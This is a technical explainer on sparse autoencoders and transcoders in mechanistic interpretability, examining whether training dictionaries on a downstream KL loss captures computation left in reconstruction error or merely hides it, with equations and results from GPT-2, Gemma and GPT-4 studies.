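# Do Downstream-Loss Objectives Remove Unexplained Computation or Hide It?

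## What a dictionary leaves unexplained and how a downstream loss is computed

Sparse dictionary learning is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. It approximates a network's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set, called the dictionary. The approximation always leaves an error, and any computation that runs through that error stays unexplained. Researchers usually train a dictionary to reproduce the internal state as closely as possible. Since 2024, some have instead trained dictionaries to preserve the network's final predictions, and the error then appears to damage those predictions much less. Such a dictionary may have captured computation that earlier ones missed. It may also have dropped information the network never used, or the network may now be reaching the same predictions by a different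 computation.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each token, which one comes next. In a transformer, the standard design, every token has its own vector of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates at layer $l$ in a form that simplifies to

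$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

where $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads. Both parts read from the stream and add their output back to it, so what one layer writes remains available to all later layers unless something cancels it. The values at any point in this process are the model's activations. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that serves as the test case for much of this work, the residual stream holds 768 numbers per token.

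Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. A feature is therefore a direction in activation space, and a dictionary needs many more directions than the space has dimensions. The dictionaries in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) start with 46,080 directions for GPT-2 small, whose activation space has 768 dimensions.

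The most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which takes in an activation vector $a$ and returns an approximation $\hat a$ of the same vector:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = D^\top z + b_d$$

The encoder ($W_e$, $b_e$) computes how strongly each feature is active, and ReLU turns off features with negative values by setting them to zero. The rows of $D$ are the feature directions. The output $\hat a$ is the sum of these directions, weighted by how active each feature is, plus a constant vector $b_d$. The reconstruction error is $e = a - \hat a$.

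A transcoder has nearly the same architecture as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore describe a step of computation, whereas an SAE's describe a state. In the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

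Two numbers summarise how a dictionary performs. L0 is the average number of features active per token, and lower is better because a person has fewer features to interpret. The cross-entropy (CE) loss increase measures how much worse the model predicts text when the dictionary's output replaces the original activations. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token, and the increase is the loss with the replacement minus the loss without it, on the same text. GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.139 on the evaluation text of Braun and colleagues, and one of their conventionally trained SAEs, with an L0 of 69.4, raises it by 0.145.

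### The local loss

Conventional training compares the dictionary's output with the vector it approximates, at the place where the dictionary sits. For an SAE at layer $l$ the objective is

$$L_{\text{local}} = \big\| a^{(l)} - \hat a^{(l)} \big\|_2^2 + \phi\, \| z \|_1$$

The first term is the squared error, usually called mean squared error (MSE). The second is a sparsity penalty, a coefficient $\phi$ times the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Braun and colleagues keep every feature direction at unit length, because otherwise the optimiser could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder loss has the same form, with the MLP's true output in place of $a^{(l)}$.

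Some dictionaries can be trained without a sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest activations and zeroes the rest, which fixes its L0 in advance, so its objective can be the squared error alone.

This loss does not depend on what the rest of the model does with $\hat a$, so training can use stored activations in shuffled order without running the later layers.

### One step of end-to-end training

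Braun and colleagues drop the squared error and measure the damage at the far end of the model. Write $f^{(k)}$ for the $k$-th of the model's $L$ layers. With an SAE inserted at layer $l$, the forward pass becomes

$$\hat a^{(l)} = \text{SAE}\big(a^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat a^{(k)} = f^{(k)}\big(\hat a^{(k-1)}\big) \ \text{ for } k = l+1, \dots, L-1, \qquad \hat y = \text{softmax}\big(f^{(L)}(\hat a^{(L-1)})\big)$$

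and the loss is

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\, \| z \|_1$$

Here $y$ is the original model's probability distribution over the next token and $\hat y$ is the distribution with the SAE in place. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when both give every token the same probability. A single training step goes as follows.

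1. The original model processes a passage, 1,024 tokens long in these experiments, with nothing altered. This yields the activations $a^{(l)}$ and the target distributions $y$.
2. The SAE encodes the activation at each token, and its output $\hat a^{(l)}$ replaces the original. The reconstruction error does not travel any further.
3. The later layers run on the replaced activations and produce $\hat y$. Attention moves information between tokens, so a poor reconstruction at one token can spoil the predictions at tokens after it.
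4. The training code computes the KL divergence between $\hat y$ and $y$ and adds the sparsity penalty.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the KL term back through the later layers to the SAE. The optimiser then updates the SAE's encoder, directions and biases, and leaves every weight of the language model as it was.

The difference from local training is easiest to see in the gradient. Under the local loss, the gradient of the error term with respect to the SAE's output is $2(\hat a - a)$, so an error of a given size counts the same in every direction. Under the end-to-end loss, the chain rule gives

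$$\frac{\partial\, \text{KL}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial\, \text{KL}}{\partial \hat y} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \hat a^{(l)}} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat a^{(l)}}{\partial \theta}$$

for the SAE's parameters $\theta$. The middle factor is the response of the later layers. Where it is close to zero, the SAE gets almost no signal to correct its error. Where it is large, a small error draws a strong correction.

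Freezing the model matters for interpretation because changing its weights leaves a different model to explain. Alex Tamkin and colleagues had trained a similar sparse "codebook" in 2023, but they adjusted the model's weights along with it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also changes the model, by adding small trainable components to its weights. It compares this approach with a TopK version of the frozen-model method, which has no sparsity penalty, so KL is the whole loss.

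The name "end-to-end" is slightly slippery in this literature. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, describes the method of Braun and colleagues as a combination of KL and MSE, but the plain loss above contains no MSE term. (A second version of theirs adds squared errors at the layers after the SAE.) Karvonen's own objective does mix the two at the SAE's layer:

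$$L = \tfrac12 \big( \| a - \hat a \|_2^2 + \alpha\, \text{KL} \big), \qquad \alpha \approx \text{MSE} / \text{KL}$$

The code recomputes $\alpha$ on every batch so that both terms carry equal weight. An SAE that scores well under this mixture must stay fairly close to the original activations. Training with $L_{\text{e2e}}$ does not impose this constraint, so evidence about one kind of SAE does not necessarily apply to the other.

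Training on a downstream loss takes more compute and time than local training. Karvonen estimates that the extra passes through the model quadruple the compute per step. The passages also have to stay in order because the later layers need whole sequences. Several SAEs can no longer share one stored set of activations. Braun and colleagues report that training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long.

### Why squared error is a poor guide

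The reason to accept this drawback is that squared error rewards a dictionary for capturing variance, whether or not the model uses it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this in terms of capacity, with squared error allocating features according to distance in activation space. Suppose activations vary along two directions, with variance 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the later layers read only the second. If a dictionary has room for one feature, using it for the first direction reduces the expected squared error by 100, while using it for the second reduces it by 1. The local loss therefore selects the first direction, and the resulting dictionary explains 99% of the variance but captures nothing that the later layers use.

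*Fraction of variance explained* is a common score for SAEs, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats it as secondary to the change in the model's loss, because it doesn't measure how the SAE's errors affect the model's performance.

Braun and colleagues concede that none of this would matter if activations were built from a small, finite set of true features, because a locally trained SAE would find them all, including the useful ones. In practice, dictionaries show feature splitting, where one feature breaks into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. In the limit, each data point could have its own feature. In GPT-2 small, they found a cluster of locally trained features for the word "by" in fine-grained contexts such as "led by", "stop by" and "Posted by". The matching features from their second end-to-end version fired on "by"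 or "from" across a broad range of contexts. They interpret this as a possible sign of feature splitting, but the evidence comes from one region of a plot that they inspected by hand.

Samuel Marks and colleagues had found in 2024 that a significant part of the causal effect on a model's output ran through the reconstruction error rather than the features. Braun and colleagues suggest that wasted capacity is "perhaps" responsible. If so, a loss that measures damage at the output should move the missing computation from the error into the features.

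### The worry about a different pathway

Braun and colleagues, who introduced the method, also raised the main objection to it. The SAE's output might take a different computational pathway through the later layers and still produce a similar output distribution. In particular, they warn, training might find a new feature that "exploits a particular transformation in a downstream layer" which the normal network leaves unused or uses for something else.

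Freezing the weights does not rule this out, because a frozen layer still accepts many inputs that the original model never produces. The end-to-end loss lets the SAE supply any input, as long as the final output distribution matches the original model's. Karvonen gives the same explanation for why training on KL alone harms reconstruction, namely that there are several plausible paths through the model.

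Chris Olah of Anthropic uses the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for reaching the output by the same computation as the original model. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), he thinks that even locally trained transcoders can be unfaithful. But there is a limit to how much their computation can differ from the original, because each transcoder has to predict the true result of a single step. Similarly, sorting algorithms that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm. The plain end-to-end loss removes that limit because it depends only on the final answer, so it leaves more room for a different method than in the cases Olah examined.

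Braun and colleagues also considered an objection based on Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They answer that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it is right to optimise for that directly. This is a fair reason to choose the better-performing of two dictionaries that are otherwise alike. It does not address the worry about pathways, since a dictionary can preserve performance through pathways the original network never used.

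Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, two of the same researchers, have since co-written *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into components. The paper states that good reconstruction of the output is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. In its counterexample, every training input gets its own component, built to give the right output on that input alone. These components match the model's output perfectly on the training data, but they form a giant lookup table that one could write down without looking inside the model. A sparse dictionary with a fixed number of features cannot give every input its own feature, but the example shows that a low output loss alone is not evidence that the components compute the output the way the model does.

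### Removed, discarded or hidden

When training on a downstream loss reduces the measured harm from a dictionary's error, one of three things may have happened to the computation that used to run through that error. Suppose a model in the middle of a quotation tracks the open quotation mark so that it can close it later, but a locally trained dictionary has no feature for this. The signal is then left in the error, and the model fails to close its quotations when the dictionary is in place.

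The unexplained computation is *removed* if end-to-end training produces a feature for "inside a quotation" and the later layers respond to it as they did to the original signal. The model then closes the quotation again for the same reason as before, which a person can now see.

Material is *discarded* if the dictionary leaves it out and the model does not use it. The same activation might record the token's exact position in a long document, which no later layer uses to predict the next word. Braun and colleagues found a real case before layer 10 of GPT-2 small, in the direction along which activations vary most. Most of that variance comes from extreme values at the first token of a passage. Their second end-to-end version reproduced the direction almost perfectly at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but badly everywhere else (0.262), while the locally trained SAE preserved it faithfully.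 They then replaced this component in the original model, at every token after the first, with its value from another text. This changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change for any of the 30 directions with the most variance. The local SAE had 593 features in a cluster that pointed partly away from this direction, and the end-to-end SAE had 2.

The computation is *hidden* if the loss is low but the model still relies on the computation, or another computation has taken its place. Suppose the dictionary still has no feature for open quotations, but a feature that fires near the ends of sentences now pushes the later layers towards predicting a closing quotation mark. On ordinary text, this is right often enough for the KL divergence to fall. Anyone who inspects the features would wrongly conclude that the model closes quotations by detecting the ends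 of sentences. A computation can also stay hidden because it is rare. The loss is an average, so a failure on one token in ten thousand barely raises it.

The output loss on ordinary text is low in all three cases, so it cannot separate them, but interventions can. One test replaces whatever the new dictionary omits with values from other text, inside the original model. If the output barely changes, the original model was not using what the dictionary omits. If the output does change, the original model was using that material, and the model with the dictionary must be matching its output by other means. A feature that appears to have captured the missing computation needs a further check, because the later layers may not handle it as they handled the original signal. Ameisen and colleagues measure faithfulness by how closely two models agree in their responses to the same perturbation.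 In the quotation example, the perturbation could be deleting the opening mark from the prompt. The original model would no longer close the quotation, and neither would a model whose dictionary had captured the signal, but a model that relied on sentence endings would still close it.

These tests can also miss computation that the network uses. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that two components can push the output in opposite directions and cancel, so that deleting both has no effect but deleting only one changes the output. An error that looks idle as a whole may therefore contain active parts. The results also depend on the choice of text. Braun and colleagues define a feature as functionally important if it helps to explain the network's behaviour on the training distribution, but a direction that is idle on ordinary web text may be in use on other kinds of input.

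## What the leftover error consists of

Adding features to a dictionary makes its reconstruction error smaller, but the error does not seem to shrink towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from GPT-4, the largest with 16 million features. They divided each squared error by the error of always guessing the average activation, so a score of 1 means that the dictionary explains nothing and 0 means a perfect reconstruction. A curve that levels off above zero fitted their results substantially better than one that falls to zero. For a dictionary of $n$ features with $K$ active at a time, the fit is

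$$L(n,K) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln K \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln K \ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln K}$$

Only the first term depends on $n$, so the second sets a floor on the error. With 32 active features, the floor is about 0.20 of the variance. The first term is then about 0.10 at 16 million features, and the dictionary would have to grow roughly 70-fold to halve that term. Allowing 128 active features lowers the floor only to about 0.18.

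The error floor is an extrapolation from the dictionary sizes people can train. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation, and so reconstruct each one perfectly with one active feature, but it would explain nothing. They suggest the floor may come from unstructured noise in the activations.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) propose another explanation, that activations lie on a curved surface. A few active features span a flat piece of space, which can match a curved surface only near the point where the two touch. They analysed 844 public SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, but only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a floor. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and more local dimensions had higher floors. In a separate experiment on 150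 artificial surfaces, curvature was the best predictor of the error left by the largest dictionaries, and the SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. Six layers is a small sample, and the paper leaves open whether the floor in real models would persist at infinite width.

The leftover error has a large effect on predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest SAE, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE gets 98.2% on a common score that compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any dictionary gets a high score.

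### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vectors themselves. "Dark matter" is their name for the part of the activations that SAEs fail to explain. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. After dropping the first 200 positions of each passage, which SAEs find easier to reconstruct, they had about 247,000 activations. They then looked for the matrix that best predicts the error $e$ from the activation $a$:

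$$B^* = \arg\min_B \; \mathbb{E}\, \| B a - e \|_2^2$$

This might work because the dictionary may be missing features. If it has no feature for some direction $v$, and its other features are orthogonal to $v$, the activation's entire component along $v$ ends up in the error, and a matrix that projects onto $v$ predicts that part exactly. Other parts of the error are harder to predict this way. For example, an SAE turns each feature on or off at a threshold, and no single matrix can reproduce the resulting jumps.

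Engels and colleagues fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, with lower shares for larger dictionaries and for those with a higher L0. The Gemma SAEs' reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, so they also checked whether the matrix was only correcting for length. If it were, the predicted error would have a cosine similarity close to 1 with the activation, but the similarity was around 0.5.

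The prediction $B^* a$ is the linear error, and the remainder, $e - B^* a$, is the nonlinear error. To see how much of the original activation remains unexplained after adding the linear error back to the reconstruction $\hat a$, they compute a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(a,\; \hat a + B^* a\big)$$

For example, if an SAE explains 80% of the variance and the matrix predicts half of the remaining 20%, the nonlinear part of the error is about 10% of the total variance.

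At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided that L0 stayed the same. All the improvement came from a drop in linear error. The features that larger dictionaries learn must therefore have been part of the linear error of smaller ones. The same pattern appeared on individual tokens.

The result is specific to these middle layers. At four other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as the SAEs got larger, although too few SAEs were available there to be sure. It also fell at a higher L0. The projected total error levels off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would apparently remain even in very large dictionaries.

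O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) give further evidence in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that linear error contains unlearned features. They trained SAEs for layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models on medical text alone, so the dictionaries did not need features for other subjects. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size, and a matrix could predict less of the remaining error. The nonlinear part of the error, however, was higher on the same FVU measure.

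Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs separately on the two parts of the error, which came from an original SAE where they were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These results fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features, but the differences are modest.

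### The effect of each part on predictions

If the persistent error had no effect on the model's output, a dictionary could omit it without harm, and a low downstream loss would be a good sign. Engels and colleagues tested this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They replaced the activation with the SAE's output, then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error and measured how much of the CE loss increase disappeared. Adding back a part that had no effect would leave the loss unchanged.

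Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size, though the linear part perhaps had slightly more effect than expected. So we cannot design a training method as if the model ignored all of the nonlinear error, which larger dictionaries at this layer do not reduce.

The proportionality holds only on average. A part of the error that matters as a whole can still contain directions the model is insensitive to, such as the one Braun and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Size is also an imperfect guide to damage, since Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors harmed predictions more than random changes of the same length. The experiment also covers only one layer of one model.

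### What the nonlinear error might be

The name "nonlinear error" suggests that the model stores some information in a nonlinear form, but the experiments do not establish this. Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i y_i}_{\text{features not yet learned}} + \;\text{Dense}(a) + \text{Introduced}(a)$$

Here the dictionary has learned the $m$ most common features, and each remaining feature $y_i$ is active with strength $w_i$. $\text{Dense}(a)$ is anything in the activation that a sparse sum of features cannot capture, such as noise. $\text{Introduced}(a)$ is error the SAE creates by getting the direction or strength of a learned feature slightly wrong.

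To find out which sources end up in which part of the error, they needed activations with known contents. They used an SAE's outputs, which are sparse sums of known features, as the activations to explain. They added random noise to these activations to simulate dense structure, and added noise to the reconstructions to simulate introduced error. Estimates of the dense noise from the linear part had a correlation of 0.98 with the true amount, and the nonlinear part had a correlation of 0.90 with the introduced noise. They therefore suspect that nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces. The same method failed on sums of purely random vectors, so it depends on how closely the artificial activations resemble real ones.

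If they are right, adding the nonlinear error back would help in the test on predictions because it cancels a distortion, not because it supplies a computation that the dictionary missed. A downstream loss could then reduce the increase in CE loss by making those distortions less harmful, without explaining anything new about the model. This would fit Karvonen's view that KL fine-tuning mostly corrects a simple error common to conventionally trained SAEs.

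Engels and colleagues made two attempts to shrink the nonlinear error. They first replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search procedure that keeps the learned feature directions but chooses the active features and their strengths anew for each activation. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. This is some evidence against the encoder being the source of most of the nonlinear error. The SAE could still introduce that error through its feature directions or its limit on how many features can be active. The search is also greedy, so it may miss better combinations of features.

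They also tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model. The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of earlier parts, so errors might carry over. These SAEs predicted only 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the overall error. The layer-20 SAE's own output predicted 50% of its nonlinear error, but this is partly because calculating that error involves subtracting the same output.

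### Good scores with the wrong features

The variance that a dictionary does explain may be in doubt too, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. The researchers then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and L0, and compared every true feature with its closest match in the dictionary.

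In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

This is less surprising given that common features carry most of the variance. Given the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature activations. The score mainly reflects how well the SAE handles these common features, and it is a poor measure of how well it handles the rare features that make up most of the list. A downstream loss has the same weakness because it is also an average.

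Frequency does not explain everything, though. In a second version, where every feature was equally common, the three weaker SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of $K$ active features per activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They did not test the ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty that Braun and colleagues used for end-to-end training.

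Results on a real model suggest the same thing. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B whose feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for SAEs without the restriction. The restricted directions could still be partly learned, because a similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. But the small gap shows that a reconstruction score depends little on getting the directions exactly right.

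Even a perfect score does not settle which features are correct. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simplest possible case, in which every activation is a multiple of one direction $v$. Take a second direction $u$ at right angles to $v$, and define two features

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

Adding $d_+$ and $d_-$ in equal amounts cancels $u$ and leaves a multiple of $v$, so for a positive amount $c$ the SAE can reconstruct $cv$ exactly as $\frac{c}{2\cos\theta}(d_+ + d_-)$. The negatives of the two features handle negative amounts. This works for any choice of $u$ and any angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, so the features of one perfect dictionary can be nearly at right angles to those of another. Deleting a feature would then have different effects in the two dictionaries. Without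 $d_-$, the reconstruction contains $\frac{c}{2}\tan\theta$ of $u$, which was absent from the original activation, and this amount grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 90 degrees.

A downstream loss does not help choose between these dictionaries either. They all return the original activation exactly, so the later layers compute what they did before and the KL divergence is always zero.

The score of an imperfect reconstruction also doesn't determine which information is missing. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proves that two dictionaries with equal squared error and equal L0 can differ in which signals a simple linear readout can still recover. In GPT-2 small, adding a term for such readouts to the training loss reduced the damage to them by about 11%, with almost the same squared error and L0. But the resulting SAEs did worse on a standard test in which the model has to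 work out which of two people receives something, so preserving information for a newly fitted readout does not guarantee that the model's own later layers can use it.

### The missing measurement for end-to-end dictionaries

Nobody appears to have published a split of an end-to-end dictionary's error into linear and nonlinear parts. Karvonen reports CE loss and squared error but does not split the error. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* compares end-to-end SAEs with other methods by CE loss. It is therefore unknown whether a downstream loss turns linear error into features, reduces the nonlinear error, or leaves both in place and makes them less harmful.

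The regression would be easy to run, since it needs only activations and the dictionary's errors. Interpreting it would take more care than for a conventional SAE, because a large linear part would not by itself mean that useful features are missing. For example, the direction that Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAE reproduced badly in GPT-2 small would probably show up as linear error, even though the model barely uses it.

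Adding each part of the error back, as Engels and colleagues did, would help tell the cases apart. If restoring the linear error left the predictions unchanged, the dictionary had probably dropped something the model did not use. If restoring it made the predictions worse, the later layers may have come to depend on the altered activations, which would suggest that the model was reaching its output through a different computation.

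## How much of the loss gap downstream training closes

Without that split, the main evidence for removal is how well a model predicts text with an end-to-end SAE in place. When an SAE is inserted, the later layers receive only what its features carry. So if end-to-end training halves the loss gap with the same number of active features, those features must carry useful information that the local SAE dropped or distorted.

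### The results on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues trained local SAEs and two types of end-to-end SAE at three layers of GPT-2 small, using about 410 million tokens of web text for each. At layer 6, they varied the sparsity penalty and compared the SAEs at L0 values from 50 to 300. At a given L0, both types of end-to-end SAE increased CE loss by less than 45% of the local SAE's increase.

Among SAEs that raise CE loss by similar amounts, the local SAE needs 69.4 active features per token (L0) for an increase of 0.145, while the plain end-to-end SAE needs only 27.5 for an increase of 0.144. The end-to-end version that also penalises squared errors at later layers needs 36.8 for an increase of 0.125. These figures don't independently support the 45% result, because any method that lowers the loss at every L0 also lowers the L0 needed for a given loss.

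The end-to-end SAEs in this comparison have fewer live features too, meaning features that are active at least once in 500,000 tokens. The local SAE has 26,000, the plain end-to-end SAE 22,000 and the second version 15,000. When the SAEs have similar L0 instead, the picture is less tidy:

| Layer | Training | L0 | Live features | CE loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 18.4 | 18,000 | 0.101 |
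| 2 | End-to-end | 18.6 | 20,000 | 0.043 |
| 2 | End-to-end, second version | 17.9 | 15,000 | 0.039 |
| 6 | Local | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| 6 | End-to-end, second version | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 74.9 | 28,000 | 0.202 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end, second version | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layers 2 and 6, the plain end-to-end SAE has more live features than the local one. Raising the learning rate reduces the number of live features in every type of SAE and worsens performance only slightly. The loss advantage is smaller at layer 10, where the end-to-end SAEs still raise the loss 65 to 71% as much as the local SAE does.

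Braun and colleagues tested whether the extra compute used in end-to-end training explains its advantage over local SAEs. They enlarged the local dictionary from 46,080 to 76,800 directions and, separately, doubled the amount of training text. Neither change noticeably improved the local SAEs' trade-off between L0 and loss.

The lower loss did not seem to make features harder to understand. For about 200 features per SAE, one language model wrote an explanation of each feature from five texts that activated it strongly, and another used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on other texts that activated it strongly. Braun and colleagues report scores for these predictions for the second version only. At similar L0, they found no difference from local SAEs. At similar CE loss increases, the end-to-end features scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no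 clear difference at layer 10. But the end-to-end SAEs in this second comparison are sparser, and Gao and colleagues found that simple explanations fit features less well as L0 rises. They also criticise this type of score because an explanation that is far too broad can still score well.

Two other clusters on the same layer-6 plot as the "by" cluster hint at what else changed. In one, the local SAE had 67 features that promote words such as "However" and "Finally" at the start of a sentence, each in a different kind of text, while the second end-to-end version had 3. In the other, the end-to-end SAE had 48 features for document boundaries and line breaks, while the local SAE had 2. Those 48 features may capture something the local SAE missed, but Braun and colleagues did not test whether they account for the lower loss.

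### A short fine-tune instead of full training

Karvonen asked whether the downstream loss is needed from the start. He trained SAEs on squared error and switched to the mixture of KL and MSE for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5 to 10% of a typical training run. The two losses differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations, so no fixed coefficient would suit them all. The balancing factor $\alpha$ adjusts for this difference and keeps the total loss at its original scale, so a sparsity penalty tuned for local training still has about the right strength.

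The code has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise $\alpha\,\text{KL}$ would equal the MSE, and the KL divergence would not affect training.

This short fine-tune reduced the CE loss increase by 20 to 50%. The experiments used TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, at four sparsity levels, and a TopK SAE with about 16,000 features on Pythia-160M, a small open model. On Gemma with 40, 80 or 160 active features, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or beat SAEs trained on the mixed loss for all 500 million tokens, and took about half the time.

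With only 20 active features, fine-tuning did worse than full training and had not converged. Karvonen suggests that more data or a different learning rate might fix this. A very sparse dictionary may also need different features, which a short fine-tune is too brief to learn. With 160 active features, training on squared error alone did about as well as full training on the mixed loss. This is a much weaker case for end-to-end training than the GPT-2 results, where the advantage held across the whole range of L0. The experiments differ in the model, the type of SAE and the loss, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results.

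Google DeepMind has since adopted the method for some of its public dictionaries. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe fine-tuning "a select few" of their dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models with the loss

$$L = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL term, and $\beta = 1$ gives Karvonen's version. They do not report how much the fine-tuning helped.

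### How large the remaining gap is

A 50% reduction in the loss gap sounds modest next to the scores above 95% that are common for SAEs. Those scores usually measure "loss recovered", which compares the SAE with the effect of setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

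Measuring the percentage of loss recovered makes poor dictionaries look good and large improvements look trivial. If zeroing the residual stream left GPT-2 small guessing evenly among its 50,257 tokens, its loss would be about 10.8. The original loss is 3.139, so the denominator would be about 7.7. The local SAE for layer 6 in the table above increases the loss by 0.228, so it would recover 97.0%. The end-to-end SAE increases the loss by less than half as much, but would score only slightly higher, at 98.7%.

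Gao and colleagues propose measuring the damage in training compute instead. Let $L(C)$ be the loss of a language model trained with compute $C$. One finds the smaller amount $C'$ that would give the same loss as the original model with the SAE inserted, and reports the ratio:

$$\text{compute recovered} = \frac{C'}{C}, \qquad \text{where } L(C') = \text{CE}_{\text{SAE}}$$

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that its largest GPT-4 SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss, but that substituting the SAE into GPT-4 gives a loss equivalent to using only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The two figures are so far apart because most of the drop in a language model's loss happens early in training, and later improvements are small and take a lot of compute.

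No one has reported how end-to-end training would affect that SAE, but a rough estimate is possible. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about the same amount, closing half the loss gap would raise the recovered compute from 10% to about 32%, and closing a fifth of it would raise it to about 16%. Either would be a real gain, but the model with the SAE would still be far behind the original.

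The gap also grows quickly as more SAEs are inserted. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a loss of 3.55 for Llama 3.1 8B with three SAEs and 7.83 with seven.

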